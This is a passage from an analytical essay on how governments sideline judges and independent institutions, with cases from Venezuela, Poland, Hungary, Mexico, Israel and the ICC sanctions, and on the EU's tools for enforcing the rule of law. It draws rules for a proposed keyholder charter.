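A single arrest had a similar effect on judges in Venezuela. In December 2009 Judge María Lourdes Afiuni released the banker Eligio Cedeño on bail. He had been in custody awaiting trial for almost three years, beyond the legal limit of two, and a United Nations panel had called his detention arbitrary. Intelligence officers arrested Afiuni at her court the same day. The next day, President Chávez demanded on television that she get 30 years in prison.

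The government said Afiuni had released Cedeño improperly, without the prosecutors present, and he did flee to the United States. But prosecutors never showed that anyone had paid her. She spent more than a year in a prison that also held women she had sentenced, and more than two years under house arrest. In 2019 a court sentenced her to five years for "spiritual corruption", meaning corruption without material gain. Venezuelan lawyers speak of an "Afiuni effect", a fear among judges of ruling against the government. Judges had little protection, because most held provisional posts and could lose them without a disciplinary case.

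### American sanctions on the International Criminal Court

A government can also put pressure on officeholders it has no power to dismiss or arrest. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes and other atrocities. It authorised an investigation in Afghanistan that could cover American personnel, and in November 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the court, and the American government says the court therefore has no authority over their citizens. The ICC says it can try anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory.

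In February 2025 Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on the International Criminal Court's staff. By the end of the year his administration had sanctioned three prosecutors and eight of the court's 18 judges. The State Department chose the targets, and none of them had a hearing first.

The sanctions freeze assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with the person. In practice they reach much further, because European banks and shops depend on American payment networks and online services. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told Le Monde that he had lost his accounts with Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking for a hotel in France. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her credit cards.

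The judges have not visibly given way. On 15 December 2025 the court's appeals chamber rejected an Israeli challenge connected to the warrants. Three days later the United States imposed sanctions on two of the judges in the majority, citing their votes. The court did begin replacing its Microsoft software with a German open-source product, in case an American company had to cut off its service.

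### Which protections held

| Target | Who could start the case | Who decided | Did a court prevent the harm in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish judges | Officers the justice minister appointed, or prosecutors | A chamber that the captured council had filled | No |
| Turkish central bankers | The president | The president | No |
| El Salvador's constitutional judges | The governing party | The same party's majority | No, police enforced the vote |
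| Slaughter | The president | The president | Only until the Supreme Court stepped in |
| Cook | The president | The president, now with a committee's advice | Yes, so far |
| Turkish judges | Prosecutors and the judicial council | The council or, for two judges, their own court, then criminal courts | No |
| Afiuni | Prosecutors, with the president's public backing | Criminal courts | No |
| ICC judges | The United States government | The same government | No |

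A rule that allows dismissal only for cause helps if somebody other than the accuser decides what counts as cause. Bukele's majority was bound by such a rule on paper, but only the judges being removed could enforce it. Immunity has the same weakness. In Poland the government's own chamber could lift it, and in Turkey the courts widened an exception until no immunity was left. Complete immunity would not solve the problem, because it would also protect a judge who takes bribes.

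When peers handle discipline, politicians don't make the accusations, but how well this protects officeholders depends on the peers' courage. In Turkey, judges and prosecutors had elected many members of the council that suspended 2,745 of their colleagues overnight, and the Constitutional Court unanimously dismissed two of its own members. An outside panel has less to fear but knows less about the work.

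Living abroad protects people from arrest. Aydın Sefa Akay, a Turkish judge at a United Nations war crimes tribunal, worked on its cases from his home in Istanbul. Turkish police arrested him in September 2016 despite his diplomatic immunity. The tribunal ordered Turkey to release him, but Turkey held him until a court convicted him the following June. Turkish police could not arrest his colleagues in other countries. But distance helps less against a country whose companies run the payment systems. The ICC judges live outside the United States and still lost their bank cards.

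Afiuni and Tuleya had each decided alone, which left no doubt about whom to punish. A panel decision spreads the risk of punishment, but only if outsiders cannot see how each member voted. The Federal Reserve publishes its members' votes on interest rates, and the ICC's judges state their dissents openly, but the EU's Court of Justice issues a single judgment with no record of who disagreed.

When votes are secret, nobody can check whether a member votes out of loyalty or for money. Peru went further in the 1990s and concealed the identities of judges in terrorism trials to protect them from murder. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in 1999 that defendants could not tell whether such judges were impartial. Publishing members' names and the reasons for decisions, but not individual votes, avoids the worst risks of both secrecy and exposure.

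### The rule for a keyholder charter

A keyholder charter should allow dismissal only for serious misconduct or lasting incapacity, never for how a keyholder voted. Conduct before taking office should count only if the candidate concealed it. Nobody who appoints keyholders should bring or judge the charges. A panel drawn by lot from senior judges in several countries should decide after a hearing, and the keyholder should stay in office until the panel rules. An arrest or a foreign sanction should not remove a keyholder from office. Keyholders should live in different countries. The keyholder body should publish the reasons for its decisions but keep individual votes in a sealed record that only the panel can open.

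## Taking away powers instead of replacing members

A government can leave every member of an institution in place but change what they can decide. The members keep their salaries and terms, so the rules on appointment and dismissal do not apply. The government may remove subjects from the institution's jurisdiction, impose a procedure that the members cannot follow, give their work or money to somebody else, or ignore their decisions.

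### Hungary's tax on severance pay

In 2010 Hungary's new Fidesz majority imposed a 98 percent tax on large severance payments in the public sector, backdated to the start of that year. The tax was popular because some people had left public jobs with very large sums. On 26 October the Constitutional Court struck it down, mainly because it was retroactive. The same day, the leader of Fidesz's parliamentary group proposed removing the court's power to review budget and tax laws. Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to write this into the constitution in November and passed the tax again, this time backdated five years.

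The court could still annul a financial law that violated one of a few rights, such as human dignity or freedom of religion. These rights did not include property or equality, which people usually invoke against a tax. In May 2011 the judges relied on dignity to annul the tax on payments from 2005 to 2009, and ordered refunds, according to D&T's *Constitutional Court scraps 98-percent special tax* (2011). But they could hardly use dignity to protect companies from the special taxes Fidesz had imposed on banks, telecoms firms and large shops.

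The government said it needed a free hand over the budget because the country had so much debt. The Orange Files' *Venice Commission Criticism of the Fundamental Law and the Fourth Amendment* records that the new constitution kept the limit on the court's power for as long as state debt exceeded half of annual output. The debt was then around 80 percent of output and never fell below half while Fidesz governed. The government therefore benefited from an emergency rule that its own borrowing could help prolong. Tisza's majority restored the court's power in 2026.

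In March 2013 Fidesz used its majority more directly, amending the constitution to include several provisions that the court had struck down. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, called this unacceptable. The same amendment confirmed that the court could review only the procedure for adopting amendments, not their content.

### Constitutional amendments in Mexico and Israel

Mexico's Congress also stopped judges from hearing challenges to constitutional amendments, and did so while a case about one was pending. Opponents had challenged the amendment requiring all judges to be elected, and the Supreme Court was about to decide whether it could review the amendment's content. On 30 October 2024 the lower house voted 340 to 133 to make amendments unchallengeable, according to Mexico News Daily's *Congress passes reform blocking court review of constitutional changes*. International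 IDEA's *‘Constitutional supremacy’ amendment is adopted* (2024) explains that the change ruled out the two kinds of constitutional action before the Supreme Court, as well as the *amparo*, a claim individuals use to defend their rights. The change took effect within two days and applied to cases already under way, according to Chambers' *Public and Administrative Law 2025* (2025).

Juan Luis Carrillo, a member of the ruling coalition, said the ban would stop "particular interests" from using the courts to reverse democratic reforms, as The Star reported in *Mexico's lower house restricts judiciary's power to challenge constitutional changes* (2024). His argument deserves some weight, because courts in many democracies cannot review amendments, and the support of two thirds of Congress and most state legislatures is a broader mandate than any court has. The timing is harder to defend, because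 the majority changed the rule during a case it might have lost.

On 5 November seven of the Supreme Court's 11 judges were ready to strike down parts of the judicial reform, but they needed eight, so the government never had to decide whether to obey a ruling against it. President Sheinbaum could have cited the new amendment to justify refusing, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico to move forward with judicial elections after Supreme Court stalemate*.

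Israel's governing coalition did not need a supermajority to limit the courts' powers. *The HCJ Strikes Back* (Cohen and Shany, 2024) explains that Israel has 13 Basic Laws instead of a complete constitution, and that parliament, the Knesset, passes them by the same procedure as ordinary laws. In July 2023 the coalition amended one of them to stop every court from reviewing whether decisions by the government or its ministers were reasonable. Until then, judges could annul a decision that no reasonable government would have made. That January, the Supreme Court had used this standard to make the prime minister dismiss Aryeh Deri, a party leader with a recent conviction for tax offences.

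Supporters of the amendment said the standard was so vague that judges could overrule ministers on policy. Three of the court's 15 judges thought they could read the amendment narrowly, so that courts could no longer re-weigh a minister's considerations but could still overturn an arbitrary decision. The majority replied that the wording did not allow this reading. They thought the government would still have had a legal duty to act reasonably, but no court could have enforced it. The judges also worried about elections, because the court had used the standard to stop outgoing governments from handing out benefits during a campaign.

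On 1 January 2024, 12 of the 15 judges held that the court could review Basic Laws in extreme cases, and a narrow majority of eight struck the amendment down. Two of the eight, the court's former president Esther Hayut and Anat Baron, had already retired and had only a few weeks left to give judgments (Sharon, 2024, *Translation of official abstract of Movement for Quality Government v. Knesset*). Without them, the vote would have been seven to six in favour of keeping the amendment.

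A court that rules on limits to its own power is judging its own case, and one of the dissenters, David Mintz, thought it undemocratic for judges to have the last word. Hayut answered that one coalition controlled the government, the single chamber of parliament and the Basic Laws, so only the court could stop it. She also wrote that the court might reconsider if Basic Laws became much harder to amend. This makes her position easier to accept, because parliament could end the court's supervision by adopting a stricter amendment procedure.

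Two days later the court used a milder remedy in a case about Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. While he was on trial, parliament had amended a Basic Law to make it much harder to declare a prime minister unfit for office. By six votes to five, the judges held that the amendment served Netanyahu personally and postponed it until after the next election. The amendment therefore survived, but Netanyahu would not benefit from it immediately.

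### Poland's quorum of 13

In early 2016 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had 12 working judges because three of its 15 seats were in dispute. A law of 22 December 2015 required 13 judges for the full bench, which heard challenges to laws from state bodies and members of parliament. So the tribunal could reach the quorum only by admitting at least one of the three judges whose election it considered unlawful. The following figures come from two Venice Commission opinions published in 2016, the *Opinion on Amendments to the Act of 25 June 2015* and the *Opinion on the Act on the Constitutional Tribunal*. The latter examined a second law, passed in July 2016.

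| Full bench | Before | December 2015 law | July 2016 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who must attend | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| Fewest votes that can annul a law | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Absences that stop a sitting, with 15 judges | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Absences that stop a sitting, with 12 judges | 4 | None needed | 2 |

The December law also required two thirds of the votes to annul a law. With 13 judges present, five could therefore block an annulment, and Law and Justice had elected five, counting the three in disputed seats. With all 15 present, blocking one would have taken six votes, but the party's judges could instead have stayed away, since any three absences would have stopped the sitting.

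The government pointed out that other European constitutional courts use two-thirds votes. The Venice Commission replied that they mostly do so for special decisions, such as banning a political party in Germany. The Czech court comes closest to the Polish rule, because it needs nine votes out of at most 15 to annul a statute. But Poland's constitution requires only "a majority of votes". The law also allowed four of the seven judges on a panel to annul a provision after an individual complaint, even though eight of 13 on the full bench could not.

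The tribunal also had to take cases in the order they arrived and give at least six months' notice before a full-bench hearing. The government said the first rule would help citizens get a decision within a reasonable time, but it would have held up urgent cases. Cases that ended in a judgment already took 21 months on average, and a challenge to a new law would have had to wait behind older cases, however urgent it was. If the tribunal referred a question to the EU's Court of Justice, every later case would have had to wait for the answer. The six-month notice period could not have made proceedings faster either.

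Because the law took effect immediately, the judges had to decide whether to follow it while reviewing it. If they followed it, 12 judges could not hear the case. They applied the constitution directly instead and annulled the law on 9 March 2016. The two judges the new parliament had by then appointed objected that a law binds a court until the court annuls it. That principle is usually sound, because a court that chooses its own procedural rules is hard to control. The Venice Commission answered that if the principle applied here, parliament could end constitutional review with a one-sentence law that took effect at once.

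The July law lowered the quorum to 11 and restored simple majorities, but it made delay easier in other ways. Three judges could send any case to the full bench, and four could then postpone it for up to six months. The prosecutor general, who by then was also the justice minister, could prevent a full-bench hearing by not attending. The law also ordered the tribunal to admit the three disputed judges, which would have given the new parliament six appointees, enough to send a case to the full bench and then postpone it. A six-month delay would have helped the government, because Andrzej Rzepliński's term as the tribunal's president ended that December. This time parliament had left two weeks before the law took effect, and the judges used that time to annul most of these provisions on 11 August.

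Even the lower quorum of 11 could keep the full court from hearing a case. In November 2016 three judges elected by the new parliament refused to sit, which left nine, so Rzepliński had to give a case about the choice of his successor to a panel of five. Law and Justice kept the same quorum in its next law, and the nine judges left in early 2026 were also too few to meet it.

### Judgments the government would not publish

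The Polish constitution requires the tribunal's judgments to be published immediately in the official journal, which the prime minister's office runs. The office refused to print the judgment of 9 March 2016 and then held back 21 later ones.

Officials said that they checked only whether the tribunal had followed the correct procedure, and that the judgment lacked the 13 signatures required by the December law, which the judgment had annulled. When the Venice Commission's delegation asked what entitled the prime minister's office to make such a check, the officials could not say. The government had not written to the tribunal to explain its refusal, and the tribunal learned of it from the media.

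Other Polish institutions limited the damage. In April the Supreme Court's judges declared that unpublished judgments were binding, and several local councils promised to apply them. In August the Supreme Administrative Court did so in a tax case. The government published the 21 judgments that month, under a provision that described them as unlawful. It withheld the two judgments on the tribunal's procedure, and a later one on its presidency, until June 2018, when the laws they concerned were no longer in force.

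Other countries avoid this problem by giving the executive no control over when a judgment takes effect. A German constitutional judgment takes effect when the court delivers it, and in Belgium publication is automatic. Poland kept its rule, and from March 2024 the coalition that replaced Law and Justice also stopped publishing the captured tribunal's judgments. The new government had better grounds than Law and Justice for doubting the tribunal, since European courts had found defects in its composition, but it too decided for itself which judgments to publish.

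### Moving the work or cutting the money

Poland's constitution protects the National Broadcasting Council but does not say who appoints the managers of public television and radio. Law and Justice said the public broadcasters had favoured its opponents. In early 2016 it gave the power to appoint their managers to the treasury minister, and that summer to a new National Media Council. The lower house elected three of its five members, all Law and Justice members of parliament, and the president chose the other two from candidates proposed by opposition parties. In December the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the Broadcasting Council must have a role in these appointments, but parliament left the new system in place. The Broadcasting Council kept its constitutional status and its power over licences.

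Mexico's President López Obrador said the country's electoral institute, INE, was too expensive and wanted to replace it, but he lacked the two thirds of Congress he needed to amend the constitution. In early 2023 his majority instead passed ordinary laws that, by INE's estimate, would have cut about 85 percent of its professional career posts. A Supreme Court judge suspended the main cuts in March, and by June the full court had annulled the laws because Congress had rushed them through without proper debate. INE kept its staff for the 2024 election. The suspension helped as much as the final rulings, because trained election workers are hard to replace once they have left.

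Mexico's transparency institute, INAI, had seven commissioners and needed five to make decisions. By April 2023 three seats were empty, and President López Obrador and the Senate did not fill them. INAI could not decide cases until August, when the Supreme Court allowed the remaining four commissioners to sit. After the 2024 election López Obrador's party and its allies had the votes to amend the constitution, and that December they abolished INAI and six other bodies, including the competition and telecoms regulators. The government said these bodies duplicated the work of ministries and wasted money. That may have been true of some of them, but INAI's main task was to overrule officials who refused to release information, and that task passed to a ministry.

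### Venezuela's court against the National Assembly

A government that controls one institution can use it to strip another of its powers. In December 2015 the Venezuelan opposition won 112 of the 167 seats in the National Assembly, just enough for the two-thirds majority it needed to choose a new electoral council. Before the new assembly met, the Supreme Tribunal, which Hugo Chávez had enlarged in 2004, suspended the results in the state of Amazonas over alleged vote-buying. Three of the four deputies affected belonged to the opposition, which fell to 109 seats and lost its two-thirds majority.

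The assembly swore in the three deputies anyway. In January 2016 the tribunal held the assembly in contempt and ruled that its acts would be void while the three sat. They soon stepped down, but the assembly readmitted them in July and the tribunal renewed its ruling. In October the tribunal let President Nicolás Maduro adopt the 2017 budget without the assembly's approval.

In late March 2017 the tribunal went further in two rulings. The first lifted the deputies' immunity and, according to *The OAS and Venezuela's Supreme Court Saga*, authorised Maduro to change criminal laws, including the military code. The second let the government form oil ventures with private investors without the assembly's consent. It also declared that the tribunal's constitutional chamber would exercise the assembly's powers, or choose a body to do so, while the contempt lasted, as DW's *Venezuela Supreme Court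 grants itself powers* (2017) reported.

The government could say that the assembly had disobeyed a court, the same accusation that critics of Poland's government were making against it at the time. But a court can enforce its order about three seats without taking over the other deputies' work. The tribunal had also still not decided, more than a year after the election, whether there had been fraud in Amazonas. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (IACHR 2017) said that the March rulings in effect cancelled the popular vote. The International Commission of Jurists' *The Supreme Court of Justice of Venezuela* (2017) called the tribunal an instrument of the executive.

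Attorney General Luisa Ortega, until then an ally of the government, denounced the rulings on television, and on 1 April the tribunal withdrew parts of both. Brewer-Carías (2018) objects that the withdrawal was also unlawful, because a court may not revise its own final judgments. It changed little, since the finding of contempt remained. In August a new constituent assembly, whose election the opposition had boycotted, took over lawmaking.

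### The rule for a keyholder charter

A keyholder charter should list the keyholders' powers and allow cuts to them only under the full amendment rule. A cut should take effect only after everyone who voted for it has faced reselection, and should never apply to a request already under review. Keyholders should set their own timetable and have a quorum low enough to meet despite a few absences or empty seats. Their decisions should take effect when they announce them, without anyone else having to sign or publish them. The charter should fix their funding for several years at a time and forbid giving their work to another body. It should also limit keyholders to approving or refusing requests, so that whoever captures them cannot use them to take over another institution's powers.

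## Enforcement from outside by the EU and the Council of Europe

Once a government controls its constitutional court, the officials it has dismissed or outvoted can only seek help abroad. Hungary and Poland belong to two organisations that can hear complaints from these officials. The European Union makes binding law for its 27 members and pays the poorer ones large sums, which it can withhold. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation with 46 members, has the Strasbourg court and the Venice Commission but no comparable funds.

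| Instrument | Who starts it | Who must agree | How long it takes | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infringement action | Normally the European Commission | The EU's Court of Justice | Five months at best, often several years | An end to the breach |
| Interim measure | The Commission, during such an action | At first, the court's vice-president | Days or weeks | Suspension of a law until the judgment |
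| Daily fine | The Commission | The same court | Months after an interim order, years after a judgment | Payment |
| Article 7 procedure | The Commission, the European Parliament or a third of the member states | Every other government, before any sanction | No case has reached a sanction | Loss of voting rights |
| Conditionality regulation of 2020 | The Commission | A qualified majority of governments | Eight months against Hungary | Nothing directly, but the state loses funds |
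| Recovery-fund milestones | The state, by asking for payment | The Commission, after consulting the governments | Until the fund closes | Nothing directly, but the money stays unpaid |
| Strasbourg judgment | The person harmed | The European Court of Human Rights | Often four years or more | Compensation and, rarely, reinstatement |
| Venice Commission opinion | The state or a European body | The commission's members | Weeks or months | Nothing |

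### Court orders and daily fines

In an infringement action, the Commission writes to the government, sets a deadline for a reply, and sues if the reply doesn't satisfy it. This process is often too slow to save an institution. Klubrádió, a Hungarian station critical of the government, went off the air in February 2021 after the Media Council refused to renew its licence. On 26 February 2026, the EU court ruled that the refusal was unlawful, but by then the station had been without its frequency for five years (Wahl 2026, *Hungary*).

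A judgment also carries no fine at first. If the state ignores it, the Commission has to sue again. The court ruled against Hungary's treatment of asylum seekers in December 2020 but did not fine Hungary until June 2024, when it imposed a lump sum of €200 million and a further €1 million a day. *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty* (McCarthy, 2026) cites both figures. Orbán's government still did not change the rules. By the April 2026 election, the daily fine alone would have come to about €670 million.

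An interim measure is much faster, as shown by the 2018 order that put Poland's Supreme Court judges back to work. The EU treaties do not provide for fines against a state that ignores one, but the court decided in November 2017 that it could impose them. That case was about logging in Poland's ancient Białowieża forest, and the court threatened Poland with a fine of at least €100,000 a day. Poland withdrew the heavy machinery and never had to pay.

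The court used this power again over Poland's rules for disciplining judges. In July 2021 its vice-president ordered Poland to suspend the Disciplinary Chamber's remaining powers over judges and the rules that punished judges for questioning a colleague's appointment. On the same day Poland's captured Constitutional Tribunal held that the EU court had no authority to issue such orders about Polish courts. Poland did not comply, so on 27 October the vice-president fined it €1 million a day.

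Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds it owed the country. The fine ran at the full rate for 534 days, until the court's vice-president halved it in April 2023 because Poland had changed part of the law. It ran at half rate for another 45 days, bringing the total to about €556 million. It ended on 5 June 2023, when the court gave its final judgment against Poland, because a fine for breaching an interim order lasts only as long as the order. To have Poland fined again, the Commission would have had to bring a second action.

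The main change in the law came in July 2022, when Poland abolished the Disciplinary Chamber and moved its work to a new chamber. President Duda picked the new chamber's 11 judges from 33 names drawn by lot, including some nominees of the captured judicial council. Parliament kept the ban on questioning appointments.

The fine alone probably didn't bring this about. A year of fines cost less than 0.1% of Poland's annual output. The EU was also withholding €35.4 billion in recovery money, equal to 97 years of fines at the full rate, and abolishing the chamber was one of the conditions for receiving it.

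The government then tried to meet another condition but failed because of its own earlier changes to the Constitutional Tribunal. In early 2023 parliament voted to move judges' disciplinary cases to the Supreme Administrative Court. Duda sent the law to the tribunal before signing it. The tribunal's judges were quarrelling over whether its president's term had expired, and for months too few attended to reach the quorum of 11. The tribunal struck the law down in December 2023, two days before Law and Justice left office.

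### Article 7 and the need for unanimity

Article 7 of the EU treaty was written for a government that abandons democracy or the rule of law altogether, and it has two stages. In the first, the member states can only issue a warning, by declaring a "clear risk of a serious breach" of the EU's values. This requires a four-fifths majority, or 21 of the 26 governments other than the accused. In the second stage, all 26 must agree that a serious and persistent breach exists. They can then adopt sanctions, including suspending the state's vote, with the support of 72 percent of the governments (instead of the usual 55 percent), representing 65 percent of the population.

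The accused state has no vote at either stage, but a single ally can block the second. The Commission opened the procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament opened it against Hungary in September 2018. The two governments promised to protect each other. After Poland's government changed, Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said he would not let Hungary lose its vote either.

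Some lawyers proposed treating the two cases as one, so that neither accused state could vote on the other. The member states never tried this. They never even held the first vote, which no single ally could have blocked, so the unanimity rule was only part of the problem. Governments were also reluctant to condemn another government whose vote they would need on other issues.

The Commission withdrew its case against Poland in May 2024. According to Wahl, ministers discussed Hungary again in May and June 2026 but did not close the procedure. Daily News Hungary reported that the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, hoped it would close by October or November.

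### Withholding money

The European Commission has several legal ways to withhold EU funds, and it used three of them against Hungary at once. The first, the conditionality regulation of December 2020, covers breaches of the rule of law that harm the EU budget, or seriously risk harming it, "in a sufficiently direct way". A government's takeover of a court can fall outside the regulation if it doesn't put EU money at risk, so the case against Hungary was mostly about corruption. The second is a rule that spending from the cohesion funds, which support poorer regions, must respect the EU's charter of fundamental rights. The third is the recovery fund set up after the pandemic, which pays a country only when it reaches agreed milestones.

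Hungary had to meet 27 "super-milestones" in its recovery plan before it could receive its first regular payment. According to IEU Monitoring, four concerned the independence of judges and 21 repeated the anti-corruption measures required under the 2020 regulation. The other two dealt with auditing the recovery money.

| EU money for Hungary | Amount blocked | Under Orbán | Under Magyar |
|---|---|---|---|
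| Cohesion funds, over corruption | €6.3 billion | No release, and about €2.1 billion expired | €4.2 billion released in October 2026 |
| Cohesion funds, over fundamental rights | The whole budget of about €22 billion | €10.2 billion released in December 2023 | €2.2 billion still blocked in October 2026 |
| Recovery fund | €10.4 billion | An advance of €920 million without conditions | Nearly all of a €10 billion request approved in November 2026 |

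The first two rows overlap because the same money could be blocked on both grounds. Estimates of the total also differ in what they count. Uitz's estimate of €35 billion at the time of the 2026 election includes €17 billion in defence loans.

Action under the 2020 regulation needs only a qualified majority, so one ally cannot block it to protect the accused government. But Poland and Hungary delayed its use by threatening to veto the EU's seven-year budget. To pass the budget, the other leaders promised that the Commission would not use the regulation until the EU court had ruled on whether it was lawful. The court upheld it in February 2022. The Commission opened its case against Hungary that April, a few weeks after Orbán won another election, and the governments voted in December.

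Hungary could still bargain with its vetoes on other subjects. In December 2022 it stopped blocking an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies. In the same package, the other governments approved Hungary's recovery plan and froze €6.3 billion of its EU funds instead of the €7.5 billion the Commission had proposed.

A year later, Orbán's political director offered Hungary's support for €50 billion in aid to Ukraine in return for €30 billion of EU money, as Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) reported. The Commission released €10.2 billion on 13 December 2023, the day before a summit on Ukraine. At the summit, Orbán left the room so the other leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine, but he blocked the aid until February.

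The Commission said it had released the money because Hungary had reformed its courts. Hungary's parliament had indeed strengthened the National Judicial Council, a body of judges elected by other judges, in May 2023. The European Commission (2026) reports that the council went on using its new powers and, in January 2026, defended judges who had come under undue pressure. The European Parliament nevertheless sued to annul the payment, and in February 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the EU court to annul it. In her *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2026), she argued that the Commission may pay only once the reforms are in force and working, and must show that the state has met each condition.

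The freeze also hurt people who had no part in the dispute. It barred new EU grants to the trusts that run many Hungarian universities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU considers restoring €4.2b funding as Hungary claims rule of law progress*. Students and researchers at those universities lost access to the Erasmus+ exchange and Horizon Europe research programmes, and ministers could blame Brussels for the loss.

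### The deadline of August 2026

Every country had to reach its recovery-fund milestones by 31 August 2026 or lose the money for good. Magyar's government took office in May with less than four months left. On 29 May he and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed on terms for releasing €16.4 billion. Euronews (2026) reported Magyar's claim that he had done in three weeks what Orbán had failed to do in three years, but Hungary still had to meet most of the conditions.

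At the deadline Hungary declared that it had met them all. It said it had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). It had also agreed to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. Orbán had refused to join. On 13 October, 34 days after Hungary reported its reforms, the member states ended the freeze under the 2020 regulation. Another €2.2 billion remained blocked over academic freedom, according to *Consiliul UE a încheiat mecanismul de condiționalitate impus Ungariei* by the Romanian agency Mediafax.

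On 20 November the Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of the 127 milestones and targets in its recovery plan. It missed only an evaluation report on tax rules, which was unrelated to courts or corruption, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark*. Hungary has two months to respond, and the Commission may then reduce the payment in proportion. The rest should arrive by the end of December, according to Infostart's *Többezer milliárd forintot fizet ki Magyarországnak még idén Brüsszel* (2026).

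### Strasbourg judgments and Venice Commission opinions

The Strasbourg court hears people only after they have tried the courts at home, which takes time even when those courts are captured. Its judgments bind the state but usually award money. The Council of Europe's member governments, acting as its Committee of Ministers, supervise whether the state complies. By a two-thirds vote, they can ask the court to rule that a state has disobeyed. They did this in the case of Osman Kavala, a Turkish philanthropist whose release the court had ordered in 2019. Turkey sentenced him to life in prison in April 2022, and he remained there after the court ruled that July that Turkey had disobeyed. The only stronger sanctions are suspension and expulsion from the Council, which would also deprive the country's people of access to the court.

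The European Court of Human Rights can order a state to reinstate a judge, but it has rarely done so. In January 2013 it told Ukraine to reinstate Oleksandr Volkov, a Supreme Court judge whom parliament had dismissed in 2010. He returned in early 2015, after a revolution had replaced the government that removed him. The court can also order interim measures, and did so for several Polish judges in 2022. In February 2023 it reported that Poland had refused to follow some of these orders. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had ruled that parts of the fair-trial guarantee in the European Convention on Human Rights did not bind the country, so the government could say it was following its own constitution when it refused.

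The Venice Commission works much faster, but governments can ignore it, as Hungary did over András Baka's term. It has more influence on governments that want to be seen to comply. According to the European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* on Poland, the speaker of the lower house asked the Venice Commission in 2026 about President Karol Nawrocki's bill on the courts, and on 16 June it advised Poland to drop the bill. The EU's institutions also cite the Venice Commission's opinions, so following its advice can become a condition for receiving EU money.

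### Venezuela leaves

Venezuela shows how a government can escape an outside court when leaving has few consequences. In August 2008 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Venezuela to reinstate three judges it had dismissed in 2003. That December, the country's Supreme Tribunal, which Hugo Chávez had enlarged four years earlier, declared the judgment unenforceable and asked the government to withdraw from the American Convention on Human Rights, the treaty that gives the court its authority. Chávez gave notice in September 2012, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. When the Supreme Tribunal took over the National Assembly's powers in 2017, the inter-American court could no longer hear a complaint about it.

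That April, after other American states had criticised the takeover, the government also gave notice that it would leave the Organization of American States, saying that foreign powers were using the organisation to interfere in Venezuela. But the government had been complaining about the court since long before the crisis, and the 2008 judgment concerned an ordinary question of judicial independence.

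A country can also leave the EU with only two years' notice, and no other member can forbid it. But Hungary and Poland would have lost market access and subsidies by leaving, whereas Venezuela lost neither when it left the convention. So Orbán and Poland's Law and Justice party stayed and bargained over each demand, which gave the EU years to apply pressure. Membership also let both governments keep their vetoes, which Hungary used to reduce the pressure.

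### Did outside pressure work?

One reading of these cases is that governments gave way when pressure was quick and expensive. Poland stopped the logging under threat of a daily fine and reinstated its Supreme Court judges within weeks of an interim order. It abolished the Disciplinary Chamber when billions of euros depended on it. Hungary strengthened its judicial council in exchange for €10.2 billion while Orbán was still firmly in power, and the council kept its new powers.

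The other reading is that the EU achieved little until voters changed the government. Orbán left most of the super-milestones unmet for more than three years, and Magyar's government completed them in less than four months. Neither Orbán nor Law and Justice gave up control of the constitutional court, and Hungary let the asylum fine grow rather than change a policy its voters liked.

The evidence fits both readings, because they concern different kinds of concession. Outside pressure won specific changes that a government could make without losing control, such as reinstating Poland's Supreme Court judges. It never made a government give up an institution it needed to stay in power. The EU's freeze on funds may also have helped Magyar win, since he made recovering the money one of his main aims, but nobody can say how much it helped. The freeze also gave his government a deadline, though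 Tisza wanted many of these reforms anyway and had the votes to pass them.

Poland's experience suggests that the timing of a release of funds matters as much as the amount. In early 2024 the Commission unblocked up to €137 billion for Donald Tusk's new government on the basis of an action plan. Presidents Duda and Nawrocki then blocked much of the plan. In February 2026 Nawrocki vetoed a law that would have restored judges' right to elect their own members of the judicial council. Wahl reports that the legal scholars John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele therefore urged the Commission to pay Hungary only for laws that were in force and being applied. But such a strict rule would have punished Tusk's government for vetoes it could not override.

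### The sovereignty objection

Euronews (2023) reported that Orbán called the freeze "financial blackmail". McCarthy, who writes for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, similarly argues that the EU turned Hungary's access to its own funds into a tool for reshaping its courts, migration policy and family law, on which many Hungarians disagree with Brussels. He also warns that Magyar's government went further than the EU asked when it removed the president and retired constitutional judges, and so weakened the offices that might have resisted later demands.

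Part of this objection is easy to answer, because Hungary agreed to the EU's treaties and courts when it joined, and other countries' taxpayers have an interest in how it spends their money. Every national court also applies EU law, so a captured court in one country affects companies and citizens from the others. The officials McCarthy wants to protect owed their posts to a single party, which limits their value as a check on anyone except that party's opponents. But he is right that the EU's conditions did not require ending the president's term early.

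The objection is stronger against how the Commission used its discretion. According to eucrim's *Spotlight AG*, the Commission did not publish its December 2023 decision to release €10.2 billion. It was also quicker to trust a friendly government in Warsaw than a hostile one in Budapest. It may have had good reasons both times, but a government under sanctions will suspect that the real test is whether the Commission likes it. Ćapeta's approach would address much of this complaint, because a state could check the published reasons for each condition and challenge them in court.

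A ruling in April 2026 may widen the dispute. In a case about a Hungarian law that restricted what minors could see about homosexuality and gender identity, the EU court held for the first time that a state can breach the EU's founding values themselves. The court limited such findings to "manifest and particularly serious" breaches. The ruling could one day let the Commission sue over the capture of a whole system of institutions instead of challenging one law at a time, but it also gives judges in Luxembourg the final say on what very general values require. It came nearly five years after Hungary passed the law and nine days after Orbán lost the election.

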